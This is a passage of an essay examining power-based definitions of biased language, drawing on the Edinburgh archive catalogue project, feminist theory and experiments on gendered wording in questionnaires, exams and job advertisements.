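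Collecting more data can also create problems. Face recognition programs have made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the obvious remedy is to add more photographs of darker-skinned women. Miceli and colleagues ask where those photographs would come from, and whether people with a long history of police surveillance would benefit from being easier to recognise. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises the same concern about efforts to balance datasets.

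Miceli and colleagues are particularly critical of research that tries to remove the personal biases of the people who label data. They interviewed some of these workers, including a retired woman in Venezuela whose monthly pension was worth about a dollar. Workers in Argentina earned about $1.80 an hour. Such workers follow a client's instructions, and on some platforms they risk a ban if they don't. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) reports that clients' instructions already contained racist, sexist and classist assumptions. If so, correcting the workers' biases would leave those assumptions in place.

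*Studying Up Machine Learning Data* gives persuasive examples, but it is a commentary. Miceli and colleagues say they did not review the literature systematically, and they don't measure how often talk of bias stops people from asking about power. A researcher could presumably study both bias and power.

They also focus mostly on companies' power over workers and users, not on how wording affects relations between groups. Annotators could produce a demeaning catalogue or a harmless one, whether they were badly paid or well paid with full control of their work. Their argument is a good reason to investigate how people make datasets, but it gives less support to a definition of biased text.

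Murray-Rust and colleagues say that because no universal standard settles what a real name is, Facebook's system reflects a position on the question, and people should argue about that position. This is a reason to drop the word "bias" in such cases rather than define it by power.

### From norms to power

Blodgett and colleagues don't set out a formal argument for a power-based definition, but one can be built largely from their claims:

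1. To call language biased is to judge it by a norm.
2. Researchers should therefore state their norm and defend it.
3. Language helps to maintain hierarchies between social groups.
4. Maintaining those hierarchies is the wrong that the word "bias" should pick out.
5. Language is therefore biased when it creates or reinforces unequal power between groups.

Ghosh and Wilson do not accept the first premise. Like Johnson, they hold that a bias may be good or bad, and they keep bias separate from harm. They imagine a program that offers flu vaccines to older adults before younger ones, which is a justified bias by age. They share the complaint about missing definitions, but a definition that includes harm would not fit their view.

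Even if the first two premises are true, they only require researchers to state a norm, and many different norms would meet that requirement. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) cites Blodgett and colleagues' call for explicit norms and responds by defining an unbiased result for each of its tests of how models treat different countries. These definitions make the norm explicit without mentioning power.

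The third premise is about cause and effect and needs evidence. The argument depends most on the fourth, which goes further than Blodgett and colleagues do. They say that some behaviour "might" be harmful because it maintains hierarchies. Defending the fourth premise requires comparing power with other norms that could serve the same purpose.

One of these is equal treatment, the familiar and seemingly fair principle that like cases should be treated alike. There are incompatible ways to satisfy it. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) describes a dispute over a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labeled "high risk". The program's defenders replied that Black and white defendants with that label were similarly likely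 to reoffend.

Both sides appealed to equal treatment, but their versions of it can conflict. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A program labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high risk, and 80% of the people it labels in each group reoffend. It has then wrongly labelled 10 of the 50 people in the first group who did not reoffend (20%), but only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%).

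Green's main objection is that equal treatment ignores what happened before the decision. A college that holds every applicant to the same grade standard will reproduce the inequalities of the schools they attended. The text of an archive's catalogue can do the same. Suppose the archive identifies people by occupation where the records give one, and otherwise by their closest relative. If the records list few occupations for women, the catalogue will identify most women as someone's wife or daughter, even though the same rule applies to everyone.

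Accuracy is another candidate, and people with different politics can often agree on the facts. But people object to "Picasso and his mistress" even though it may be accurate. A text can also be inaccurate without being biased. The reviewer of *Bias* points out that people who once believed the sun went round the earth were following their evidence. Accuracy also does little to help a cataloguer choose which true facts to include.

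Respect explains the complaint about the Picasso portrait better. It also explains how equal treatment can be wrong. The reviewer retells a player's remark that the football coach Vince Lombardi treated everyone the same, "just like dogs". Sangiuliano's entry *Discrimination* in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes an account on which people show disrespect when they fail to give someone's interests equal weight. This account does not limit disrespect to groups with little power.

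Critics who focus on social hierarchy reply that these norms deal with symptoms. Green draws on the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who hold that the basic problem is a social order in which some groups treat others as inferior, and that lost opportunities and insults result from it. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) similarly argues that many criticisms of fairness research are really calls for equal social relations. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) describes a related idea already present in American legal thought, "anti-subordination", the view that discrimination law should dismantle hierarchies even if this requires treating groups unequally. It notes that machine learning fairness researchers rarely gave this as a motive.

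The reply works well for the archive's rule and the Picasso portrait, since both present women as less important than men. It works less well for Sangiuliano's "Harmless Termination" case, in which an employer fires a woman because she is a woman, but she soon finds a better-paid job. Nobody learns the motive, and the firing adds nothing to the disadvantage of women as a group. The firing still seems wrong, and disrespect explains why more easily than hierarchy does. A contemptuous description in a diary that nobody reads would be a similar case for texts. A defender of the power-based definition could consistently call the description disrespectful but not biased, although many people would find that odd.

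Philosophers also disagree about why subordination is wrong. Sophia Moreau bases part of her account of wrongful discrimination on subordination, and Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, objects that she never explains when and why subordination is wrong. Viehoff, in *Subordination and the Wrong of Discrimination*, notes that it may be wrong in itself or only because of something else. If it is wrong because it involves disrespect, for example, then respect is the more basic norm, and power is a useful sign of where to look for violations. If it is wrong in itself, someone still has to say which inequalities of power count as subordination. For example, teachers have power over their pupils, but a school handbook that reinforces that power is not obviously biased.

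## What does the power-based definition say?

Havens and colleagues needed a definition for a practical reason. Staff at the University of Edinburgh's archives were trying to deal with biased wording in their online catalogue but had no systematic way to measure it, and the researchers planned to train a program to help. Their 2020 definition covers written and spoken language and has three parts:

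- Power: biased language "creates or reinforces inequitable power relations among people".
- Harm: it harms some people through "simplified, dehumanizing, or judgmental words or phrases that restrict their identity".
- Privilege: it privileges other people through "words or phrases that favor their identity".

The original definition is a single sentence, and its grammar doesn't make clear how power, harm and privilege are related. Harm and privilege could be extra conditions that a text has to meet, or they could describe how biased language affects power. A strict reader would call a text biased only if it involved all three.

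### What each part requires

"Inequitable" means unfair, not just unequal, so the definition excludes the school handbook, since few people think it's unfair for teachers to have some authority over pupils. But Havens and colleagues give no test for which inequalities are unfair, so anyone who applies the definition has to supply one.

The definition also leaves unclear whether the power part concerns intent, effect or meaning. Intent seems unnecessary, because Havens and colleagues accept that powerful people can exclude others without meaning to. The verbs "creates" and "reinforces" suggest effect. If so, calling a sentence biased is a claim about its effect on readers, which would be almost impossible to confirm for one entry in an archive's catalogue. Havens and colleagues cite an experiment on masculine wording in questionnaires, but it provides evidence about a type of wording, not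 about a particular sentence.

In practice, Havens and colleagues have relied on meaning in context. For their 2022 dataset, they had annotators consider how a description relates to social hierarchies in present-day Britain, and did not measure readers' reactions. Perhaps the most workable reading is that wording is biased if it belongs to a type that tends to reinforce an unfair inequality when many people use it. A single description could then be biased even if it changed nothing by itself, but there would still need to be evidence that this type of wording tends to reinforce the inequality.

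The harm part of the definition is easiest to apply to dehumanising and judgmental words. A cataloguer who compares refugees to vermin dehumanises them, and one who calls a campaigner for women's votes "shrill" judges her. "Simplified" is much broader. The Edinburgh catalogue contains the line "He obtained surgical qualifications from Edinburgh University in 1873", which describes a man only by his training. If simplification alone made language biased, almost every short description would be biased.

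The part of the definition about power has to distinguish the two cases, because the words "restrict their identity" fit both. A reader who knows only about the man's qualifications has a restricted view of him too. But describing a man only as a surgeon doesn't rank him unfairly below anyone, whereas describing a woman only as somebody's mistress repeats an old habit of ranking women by their men. The power condition also limits which judgments count as biased. An entry that calls a slave trader cruel judges him, and that may be all readers learn about him, but it doesn't reinforce anybody's unfair power over slave traders.

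It seems better to treat harm as sufficient for bias, although the "and" before the privilege part of the definition suggests that harm alone is not enough. Havens and colleagues reprint "All girls are sensitive" as an example of biased text, and no word in it favours boys. They could reply that demeaning girls raises boys by comparison, but then any harm would count as privilege for somebody else, and the privilege part would add nothing.

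Language can also privilege one group without obviously harming another. Suppose a catalogue calls most of its male professors "distinguished" and lists the posts of equally successful female professors without comment. No phrase demeans the women, and no entry about a man is objectionable by itself, but a reader who compares the entries could reasonably call the catalogue biased. Joining harm and privilege with "or" instead of "and" would fit this case better.

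The definition also refers to "words or phrases", which makes omissions hard to classify. Havens and colleagues say in the same paper that a dataset can oppress people through omission. The line about the Picasso portrait contains a phrase to object to, "his mistress". A line that named the three other sitters and left her out would arguably be worse, but it would contain no such phrase.

### Where the ideas come from

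The idea that language can reinforce power comes largely from critical discourse analysis, whose practitioners study language together with the people who produce and interpret it and their society. *Towards Gender Biased Language Classification* (Havens, 2022) borrows from one practitioner, Norman Fairclough, the distinction between a text's internal relations, such as those between its words, and its external relations to social events, practices and structures. In the Picasso line, the words "his" and "mistress" are internal, while the habit of identifying women by their relationships with men is external. A program that searched for a list of offensive words would miss that habit. Practitioners are also interested in how language challenges power. For example, people have used "queer" both as an insult and as a proud description of themselves, so the word alone doesn't show which meaning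 is intended.

Havens and colleagues take the idea of situated knowledge from the feminist theorist Donna Haraway. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) attacks the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere. She argues that everyone sees from a particular position, and that people can be objective only if they take responsibility for theirs. A cataloguer who writes impersonally, for example, has still chosen what to mention. Haraway also rejects relativism, the view that all perspectives are equally good, as another god trick. She thinks that people with little power often see more clearly how power works, but that their views need scrutiny too.

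Standpoint theory, which Havens and colleagues take from the philosopher Sandra Harding, similarly holds that researchers should begin from the lives of people whom the dominant groups have excluded. In *Strong objectivity*, Harding (1995) also separates objectivity from neutrality. If distorting interests have already shaped a research project, neutrality can get in the way of correcting them. For example, archivists sometimes save time by copying a collector's descriptions into the catalogue. They may feel neutral, but they are passing on the collector's opinions.

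The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality is that characteristics such as race and gender combine to produce different experiences of privilege and oppression. Havens and colleagues infer that no single characteristic makes a person dominant or minoritised. This complicates their definition, in which biased language harms some people and privileges "other people", because the same person can be both harmed and privileged. For example, an entry that introduces someone only as "Lady Smith, wife of the governor" favours her for her rank and restricts her as a woman.

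The terms "dominant" and "minoritised" come from *Data Feminism*, a 2020 book by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. Two of the book's seven principles are to examine power and to challenge it. The others concern emotion and the body, fixed categories, plural viewpoints, context, and the hidden labour behind data. These principles shaped the method that accompanies the definition more than the definition itself.

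Haraway and Harding mainly asked how people can know the world better, not which phrases harm people. Havens and colleagues therefore needed a further argument to connect a limited viewpoint to a harmful description.

### The method

The definition does not identify who has power in a given setting, so Havens and colleagues also propose a method for finding out. Researchers using this method examine power relations, explain which bias they are studying and apply NLP techniques, ideally at the same time.

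To examine power relations, researchers first identify five groups of stakeholders: themselves, the people who produced the data, the institutions that provide access to it, the people it represents and the people who use it. They record which groups are dominant and which are minoritised, and try to work with members of all five. They also answer four questions. Havens and colleagues at Edinburgh adapted these questions from work on feminist community archives and published their first answers in 2020.

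| Question | Edinburgh's first answers |
|---|---|
| Who or what does the research include? | The research team and current archive staff, with some visitors to follow |
| Who or what does it exclude? | Former staff, the people in the records and most visitors |
| How does it define knowledge? | As having many sides, with the labelled dataset as one interpretation of gender bias |
| Who has agency, and who can gain power? | The researchers have agency, and archive staff and people who do not identify as male could gain power |

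The people the catalogue might demean are those in its records, but many are long dead, and some of the material dates from the first century AD. When researchers cannot work with a group, they write a data biography, which records who collected and owns the data, and where, when, how and why it was collected and stored.

A data biography can help explain wording that would otherwise look like an individual's choice. Many archives take their subject terms from the Library of Congress, which once used the heading "Jewish Question" for what is now "Jews". A cataloguer who used the old term may have been following the standard of the time. The biography can also identify the intended readers. Until about 2015, Edinburgh's cataloguers wrote mostly for other staff, who then helped visitors find things.

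The method is less helpful when stakeholders disagree. Havens and colleagues tell researchers to begin from the perspective of minoritised people but to give equal weight to what they learn from each group. Haraway would probably object, because she called the "equality" of positions "a denial of responsibility and critical inquiry". Equal weight also doesn't resolve a disagreement in which, for example, the archive's staff defend a phrase that its visitors find demeaning.

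The Edinburgh team's answers were a first version, and the last was incomplete because the team had yet to give examples of how its research would empower people who do not identify as male. This gap is important because the method is supposed to change who has power as well as describe it. Havens and colleagues allow that a system's likely harms may outweigh its benefits, in which case researchers should not build it.

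### A doctor's career

*Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2025) discusses a harder entry from the Edinburgh catalogue, one with no derogatory words. It describes Dr Susan Binnie Anderson (1898–1975). According to the entry, as a young married woman with two small children, "she found it difficult to keep her medical career going". She tried twice to return to medicine full-time, "but this just wasn't to be".

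Havens and colleagues give two readings. One is that the entry reflects an assumption that a young wife and mother cannot have a medical career, and leaves out the part that a male-dominated society may have played. The other is that Anderson's difficulty may have come from being a parent, not from being a woman. The entry gives no information about her husband, who may also have struggled to keep his career going. Havens and colleagues expect some people to see gender bias in the entry and others not to.

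The relevant inequality of power is between women and men at work and at home. "This just wasn't to be" makes the end of Anderson's full-time career sound like fate. It gives readers no reason to ask whether employers turned her away, or whether someone else could have looked after the children. If bias is judged by meaning, this is a fairly good argument that the entry reinforces the inequality. The entry's effect on readers is unknown because nobody has studied them. A complaint about intent would be weak, since the tone is sympathetic. The entry also records that she tried twice, which might prompt a reader to ask what stopped her.

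The entry fits the harm part of the definition less well. It is not dehumanising and hardly judgmental, so the only remaining criterion is "simplified". But it presents Anderson as a doctor, a wife and a mother, which is more than many people get in a catalogue. It simplifies only the explanation of what happened to her career. The 2025 paper also narrows the definition from "identity" to "gender identity", and the entry does not misdescribe Anderson's gender. The entry meets the harm part only if restricting an identity includes suggesting limits on what a woman can do. Havens and colleagues probably intend this, but they do not say so explicitly.

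No word in the entry privileges anyone by favouring them. Anderson's husband may benefit from being left out, since readers learn nothing about what he did or didn't do at home, but the definition covers only privilege that comes from words or phrases.

A reader who required all three parts would therefore not call the entry biased, while one who accepted implied harm as enough might. The second approach seems closer to what Havens and colleagues want, but it would help to check how the catalogue describes doctors who were fathers. If it often presents children as an obstacle for mothers and rarely mentions them for fathers, the argument for bias becomes much stronger.

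An archivist could also improve the entry without settling the dispute. If the records show why Anderson's attempts failed, the archivist could add the reason. If they don't, the archivist could write that she tried twice without success, which removes the suggestion of fate without claiming anything the archivist doesn't know.

### Is all language biased?

In their 2020 paper, Havens and colleagues argue that "all language is biased" because it records the interpretations of people from a particular time and place, with a particular worldview. They also define biased language as language that creates or reinforces unfair power. Together, these claims have the odd implication that all language creates or reinforces unfair power, including a catalogue entry that reads "Letter, two pages, 1873".

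They probably use "biased" in two senses. A text can be biased because somebody wrote it from a particular viewpoint, or because it contributes to an unfair inequality. The first sense doesn't help an archivist decide which entries to review, because it applies to every text, while the second applies only to some.

Haraway gives little support for equating having a viewpoint with being biased. She writes that showing bias in science "proved too easy", and she wanted an account of how some partial views can be better than others. For her, having a viewpoint makes objectivity possible and is not in itself a defect.

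Havens and colleagues also distinguish between texts in practice. They planned to present the program's results as potentially biased text for a person to check. Checking would be pointless if every entry were biased in the relevant sense.

A more modest claim, that any text may be biased in a way its author did not consider, is easier to defend. Havens and colleagues give the example of GAP, a dataset of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Its creators wanted to provide an unbiased source for training NLP systems but assumed there are only two genders. GAP could therefore reduce bias between men and women while still excluding everyone else.

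On this view, the useful questions about a text are where its bias lies, whom it affects and how serious it is. The definition and method help answer the first two but include no scale of seriousness, so a vicious slur and "this just wasn't to be" could both count as biased. An archive with thousands of entries to revise would need some other way to decide which to revise first.

### Eliminating bias or making it visible

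In their 2020 paper, Havens and colleagues also argue that the situated nature of data makes "the elimination of bias impossible", but in their conclusion they advise researchers to "put eliminating bias at the center of their research".

Advice to eliminate bias can be consistent with the claim that eliminating it is impossible. A hospital can aim to eliminate infections while knowing that some will occur. But such a goal makes sense only if people can get closer to it. People can reduce the number of phrases that reinforce unfair power, so the advice makes sense when bias is defined by power. It doesn't make sense when bias means having a viewpoint, because a rewritten entry has a viewpoint too. The argument for impossibility works best for this second sense.

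Havens and colleagues' main reply is that researchers can make bias visible even if they cannot remove it. By 2025, they were arguing that it is sometimes better to manage bias than to eliminate it. Archivists have a particular reason to agree, since biased descriptions are evidence of past injustice.

Removing gendered words can also harm the people it is supposed to help. At a workshop that Havens and colleagues held with ten archivists, librarians and other heritage staff, one participant said that records often identify a woman only by a title and surname, such as "Mrs. MacDonald". Deleting "Mrs." would remove some of the little information there is about her. Another participant described a painting of a couple in which "Mrs." had helped to identify the wife. Further research showed that she had brought a great deal of money to the marriage, which allowed the couple to build a substantial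 art collection. Participants suggested adding dates to descriptions and keeping old versions instead of overwriting them.

Making bias visible has limits, however. A visitor who reads a warning beside "his mistress" still reads the phrase, and the warning doesn't give the woman's name. The argument about historical evidence also doesn't apply to a new job advertisement, where changing the wording would be simpler. Havens and colleagues accept that removing bias is suitable for some uses.

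### Positionality instead of bias

Murray-Rust and colleagues go further. They would rather discuss a language model's positionality than its bias, because they think the word "bias" implies that an unbiased position exists. They argue that models speak from somewhere, and that people should ask where. They disagree with companies, which they say present their models as speaking from nowhere, with no position of their own. They also reject the view that models speak from everywhere because they have learned from so many people.

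On their account, a model's position builds up in layers, from the training text through later training and the developer's instructions to the conversation with a user. At each layer, they distinguish the position of the people involved, the behaviour those people intended and what the system actually does. For instance, the creators of C4, a large collection of web text, tried to make it safer by filtering out harmful content, but the filter also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

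A model's position can also change depending on how it is used. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite research in which the framing of the context explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political test. A developer therefore could not expect one description of a model's position to hold everywhere.

They consider two objections. The first is that feminist thinkers developed positionality for marginalised people whose knowledge others dismissed, so applying it to corporate products may be wrong. They answer that they are using it to challenge the excessive trust people place in these products. The second is that a model has no life experience and cannot take responsibility for what it produces. They agree, but argue that people respond to its output as if someone were speaking, so asking what position the output reflects is still useful.

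"Positionality" is a good name for what Havens and colleagues seem to mean when they write that all language is biased. Using it that way would leave "bias" free for wording that contributes to unfair inequality. But it would not fully replace "bias", because someone could know who wrote the Anderson entry, when and from what point of view, and still not know whether anything was wrong with it. Murray-Rust and colleagues hope that people who state their positions will be easier to challenge, but a challenger will still need a reason to object, such as unfair power.

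## Does biased wording create or reinforce inequality?

Researchers can look for evidence that wording "creates or reinforces" unfair power. Havens and colleagues cite an experiment by Vainapel, Shamir and colleagues (2015). *The dark side of gendered language* compared two versions of a questionnaire about academic motivation, one using grammatically masculine forms for everybody and the other using neutral forms such as "he or she". Women who answered the masculine version reported valuing their academic work less and caring less about learning for its own sake than women who answered the neutral one. They also reported less confidence in their abilities than men who answered the masculine version.

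Havens and colleagues conclude that the masculine wording restricted the women's identity and influenced them to behave as stereotypes would predict. But the questionnaire recorded only what the women reported about themselves, not their behavior. Vainapel and colleagues instead conclude that masculine wording may make a questionnaire less accurate. The women's motivation may not have changed, and a university that used the masculine version could then wrongly conclude that its female students cared less about their courses. Acting on that conclusion might harm women, but the harm would come from a bad measurement, not from women conforming to a stereotype.

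Someone who says that wording reinforces inequality could be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Wording changes how readers think about the people it describes. Researchers can test this by randomly giving readers different descriptions of the same person or group and comparing their responses.
- Wording changes what the people it describes or addresses do. To test this, researchers have to vary the wording at random and record behaviour, such as exam answers or job applications.
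- Wording sustains inequality across a society. Experiments on individuals can't establish this alone, because an effect may fade, or disappear once everybody adopts the new wording. Researchers would need to compare whole job markets or countries over time, and these differ in many other ways.

### What readers think

In German, the masculine plural "Doktoren" can refer to doctors of any gender. Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, tested whether such words make people think mostly of men. They repeated a 2001 experiment with 2,697 participants, up from 90 in the original. Participants named celebrities, such as three politicians or three singers, and the researchers counted how many were women.

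The main comparison used answers from 1,479 people, who could each name up to 12 celebrities. Those who saw masculine forms named 2.5 women on average. Those who saw both forms, as in "Doktorinnen und Doktoren", named 3.6. A third group saw a spelling with a capital I in the middle, "DoktorInnen", and named 5.5. Some of them may have read it as the ordinary feminine plural, which differs only in that letter, so the comparison between masculine and paired forms is probably more informative.

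The difference between the masculine and paired forms was 0.51 in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. This is good evidence that the masculine form brings fewer women to mind. That could matter when, for instance, a manager asks colleagues to suggest people for promotion, but people can forget to mention women without thinking less of them.

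Evidence about judgements of individuals is less consistent. Brohmer and colleagues cite a study in which people considered men more suitable than women for a senior post when the advertisement used a masculine job title, but not when it used both the masculine and feminine forms. They also cite conflicting findings.

Medical records are probably closer to an archive's catalogue, since a professional describes somebody for other people to read later. In *Do Words Matter?* (2018), Goddu and colleagues gave 413 medical students and trainee doctors a note in either neutral or stigmatising language about the same imaginary man with sickle cell disease, a painful blood disorder. Those who read the stigmatising note had more negative attitudes towards him, averaging 20.6 instead of 25.6 on a scale from 7 to 35. The trainee doctors among them also chose less intensive treatment for his pain. A doctor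 could talk to and examine a real patient, which might weaken the note's effect.

Wording may also affect attitudes towards whole groups. Kricheli-Katz and Regev (2021), in *The effect of language on performance*, cite a 2019 study by Tavits and Pérez which found that gender-neutral pronouns reduced bias in favour of traditional gender roles and led to more positive attitudes towards women and LGBT people in public life. People expressed these attitudes in a survey, so the study does not show whether they vote or hire differently as a result.

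### Exam results

Kricheli-Katz and Regev tested whether wording affects performance as well as opinions. Hebrew verbs have masculine and feminine forms, and the masculine is the default for people in general. The researchers gave Israeli adults six maths questions online, with instructions that used either the masculine or the feminine form of "answer", chosen at random. Their main analysis covers 759 people born in Israel.

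Women scored 59.5% on average when the test addressed them in the feminine and 54.5% when it used the masculine. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual threshold of 5%. Women also spent over a minute longer on the feminine version. Men did worse on that version, scoring 64.0% instead of 70.1%. Because there was no neutral version, the experiment can't show whether the masculine form lowered women's scores or the feminine form raised them.

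The researchers explain this by "stereotype threat", the theory that people do worse at a task when something reminds them of a stereotype that their group is bad at it. They tested this with a reading comprehension exercise about empathy, where the stereotype favours women. This time, women did better with the masculine form, scoring 56.6% instead of 51.0%.

The same wording seems to help or hurt women depending on which stereotype it brings to mind. This fits "reinforces" better than "creates", since the explanation depends on a stereotype people already know. It also means nobody could tell from the masculine verb alone whether a test puts women at a disadvantage.

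Cohen, Karelitz and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-Neutral Language and Gender Disparities*, studied a change in the wording of Israel's university entrance test. In December 2009, the institute that runs the test switched from addressing candidates in the masculine singular to the masculine plural, which Hebrew speakers also use for mixed groups. The institute used some sections both before and after the change, so the researchers could compare answers to identical questions. They had data on 45,082 people who took one of the maths sections.

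Women's success rate on maths questions that had used the masculine singular rose by 1.5 percentage points relative to questions that didn't address the candidate. That was roughly a fifth of the gap between men and women in maths, which was about eight points. The change in wording had no detectable effect on men, or on women's answers to verbal questions.

This is better evidence than an online test, because the candidates had a strong reason to do well. But only about 12% of the maths questions had used the masculine singular. If women improved only on those, their overall maths success rate would have risen by about 0.18 points (1.5 × 0.12), or around 2% of the gap. Cohen and colleagues point out that their method would miss any improvement on the other questions, so the true effect could be larger.

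They also repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time treating two randomly chosen questions as the affected ones. Fewer than 10% of these runs produced a larger effect than the original analysis, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation. Kricheli-Katz and Regev also worked on this study, so it would be useful for another team to look for the same effect in a different exam.

### Job advertisements

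Job advertisements are more directly connected to pay and status than exams that affect university admission. Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) analysed more than 4,000 job advertisements in *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*. Advertisements in male-dominated fields used more words associated with stereotypes of men, such as "competitive" and "leader". Words associated with stereotypes of women, such as "support", were about equally common in male-dominated and female-dominated fields.

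The researchers then wrote masculine and feminine versions of the same advertisements. For example, the masculine version might mention a company's "dominance" of its market where another would mention its "excellence". In one experiment, 63 female students rated the appeal of jobs from 1 to 7, giving the masculine versions an average of 4.16 and the feminine versions 4.50. In another, 118 female students rated a job as an estate agent, and the averages were 3.86 for the masculine version and 4.34 for the feminine version. Women who read the masculine version of this advertisement expected to fit in less well but were just as confident that they could do the job.

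The paper's title claims that the wording "sustains" inequality, but these students were rating jobs for course credit, and none of them applied for one. Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, looked at what job seekers did. They first studied 296,000 American job postings and 487,000 job seekers, according to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*. When the wording was one standard deviation more feminine, the probability that a woman would enquire about the job, compared with a man, was only 0.3% higher.

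Employers had chosen the wording themselves, so this result could reflect other differences between the jobs. Castilla and Rho therefore also ran an experiment, in which about 1,500 people saw an advertisement with masculine, feminine or neutral wording for a part-time research assistant job. The wording had no statistically significant effect on whether women applied. According to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*, the researchers recruited these people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They may not be typical of people looking for, say, an engineering job.

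These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gaucher and colleagues. A word like "dominance" might make a job slightly less appealing without changing whether anyone applies, because applicants also care about pay, hours and location. But replacing such words probably won't bring an employer many more female applicants.

Masculine pronouns exclude women more obviously and may have stronger effects. In *The impact of gender-exclusive language on women's anticipated ostracism*, Rosenberger and Claypool (2023) published their predictions and methods in advance, then repeated a 2011 experiment, this time with 176 female students. Some read a job description that used "he" and "guys", and the rest read one that used "he or she" and "employees". On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the chance that colleagues would ignore or exclude them at 5.08, compared with 3.34 for the second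 (d = 1.16). The first group also expected to be less motivated (d = −0.73).

These are large effects, but the women were only imagining a job. Rosenberger and Claypool also acknowledge that "he" is now so unusual in job descriptions that some participants may have guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly. In one of the 2011 experiments, judges rated the women's facial expressions and other reactions during an interview without knowing which wording the women had heard. The women reacted more negatively to the masculine wording, so guessing is less likely to be the whole explanation.

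### From individuals to a society

Even if wording changes who applies for a job, changing every advertisement might not make the job market more equal. In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (2023, revised 2026), Del Carpio and Fujiwara randomly chose which advertisements on a hiring website for technology jobs in Latin America would use gender-neutral Spanish. More women applied to the neutral advertisements, but only when few of the other advertisements they looked at were also neutral.

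Del Carpio and Fujiwara's explanation is that applicants treat neutral wording as a sign of what the job is like. If only one company uses it, women may infer that this company is unusually welcoming. If every company uses it, the wording no longer distinguishes one company from another. They therefore think that universal adoption could have a negligible effect, at least in the short term. Their experiments can't rule out a slower change, for instance if girls who grow up reading neutral advertisements come to think of programming as a job for anyone.

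In *What Job Would You Apply To?*, 5,679 people in five Latin American countries compared pairs of advertisements for the same job, and inclusive wording increased women's stated interest. But participants saw the two versions side by side, so they were bound to notice the contrast, and the effect may depend on it.

Comparisons between countries cover whole societies, but they rarely make causes easy to identify. Kricheli-Katz and Regev compared the maths scores of 15-year-olds in 59 countries in 2015. On average, boys were 6.15 points ahead of girls in countries whose languages have grammatical gender, and 1.90 points ahead elsewhere. The difference between these gaps is very small, since the scores have a standard deviation of about 100. The researchers also warn that, because languages are part of cultures, other cultural differences could explain it. Grammatical gender is a feature of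 a whole language, whereas an archivist who writes "his mistress" has chosen those words.

Changes in government policy might provide better evidence. Cohen and colleagues mention that California and New York require gender-neutral language in official documents, and that France adopted similar rules in 2015 and reversed them in 2022. Researchers could compare these places with similar ones whose rules did not change. But official documents are a small part of what most people read, so any effect on pay or employment would be hard to detect.

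The evidence is even more limited for archives. Most of the experiments test wording that addresses readers or tells them who a job is for, and they measure effects within minutes or hours. Many of the people in a catalogue are dead, so its wording can't change their behaviour. The research on medical notes and German nouns makes it plausible that the wording could influence what visitors think of those people, or of women in general, but it doesn't establish that the entry about the Picasso portrait reinforces inequality in Britain today.

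### Wrongs without measured effects

A supporter of the power-based definition could reply that some wording is wrong whatever its effects. Suppose a bank clerk addresses white customers as "Mr" or "Mrs" and black customers by their first names. The black customers have good reason to complain without first proving that they saved less money or applied for fewer loans as a result.

This reply is convincing, but it changes the definition. It replaces a causal reading, in which wording is biased because of its effects, with an expressive one, in which wording is biased because of what it conveys, for instance that some people deserve less respect than others. The definition would then have to replace "creates or reinforces" with something like "expresses or endorses" when it refers to inequitable power relations.

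Havens and colleagues seem to combine the two readings. They write that biased language "causes" representational harms, and cite the questionnaire experiment as evidence. But they also describe representational harm as restricting someone's identity through exaggerated or simplistic language. If the wording itself is the restriction, they don't need an experiment to show that the wording causes it.

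They also hold that people can be harmed "whether or not" they realise it. This fits an expressive reading but doesn't require one. If a biased program refuses someone a loan, that person goes without the money even if they never find out why.

The choice of reading affects which texts count as biased. A job advertisement that calls a company "competitive" demeans nobody, so it is probably not biased on the expressive reading. On the causal reading, it would be biased if it kept women out of good jobs, although Castilla and Rho's findings suggest that such wording rarely does. A contemptuous remark that influences nobody would be biased on the expressive reading but not on the causal one.

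An expressive reading still needs evidence of what people understand the words to mean. Rosenberger and Claypool asked participants whether the job description favoured one gender, on a scale from 1 (women) to 7 (men). The version with "he" scored 6.15 and the version with "he or she" scored 3.89. If some women guessed the purpose of the study, that casts doubt on their answers about motivation. It is less of a problem for these ratings, because a woman who notices that "he" leaves her out is reporting the understanding that the researchers wanted to measure.

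Supporters who adopt the expressive reading can no longer assume that rewriting a catalogue will make anyone more equal. They can say the new wording is more respectful, which may be reason enough to make the change. But Havens and colleagues also want NLP research to empower minoritised people, and whether better wording does that is still a causal question.

A possible compromise is to treat demeaning treatment as part of inequality and not just a cause of it. When the clerk uses first names only for black customers, the bank is already treating them as inferior. This view keeps the connection with power and doesn't depend on a later effect. It works best when someone with authority routinely speaks to people directly. It is harder to apply to the woman in the Picasso portrait, who is dead and never dealt with the archive. The archive can still convey to living visitors that a woman matters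 less than the men beside her, but researchers would have to test whether visitors come to believe it.

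## Can people apply the definition to real text?

An archive cannot run an experiment on every line of its catalogue to find out whether it reinforces inequality, so it needs an easier way to review the text, such as asking trained people to label the entries. The Edinburgh team tried this on almost 400,000 words of the university's archive catalogue, then trained programs on the labels and showed the results to archive staff.

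### From a concept to labels

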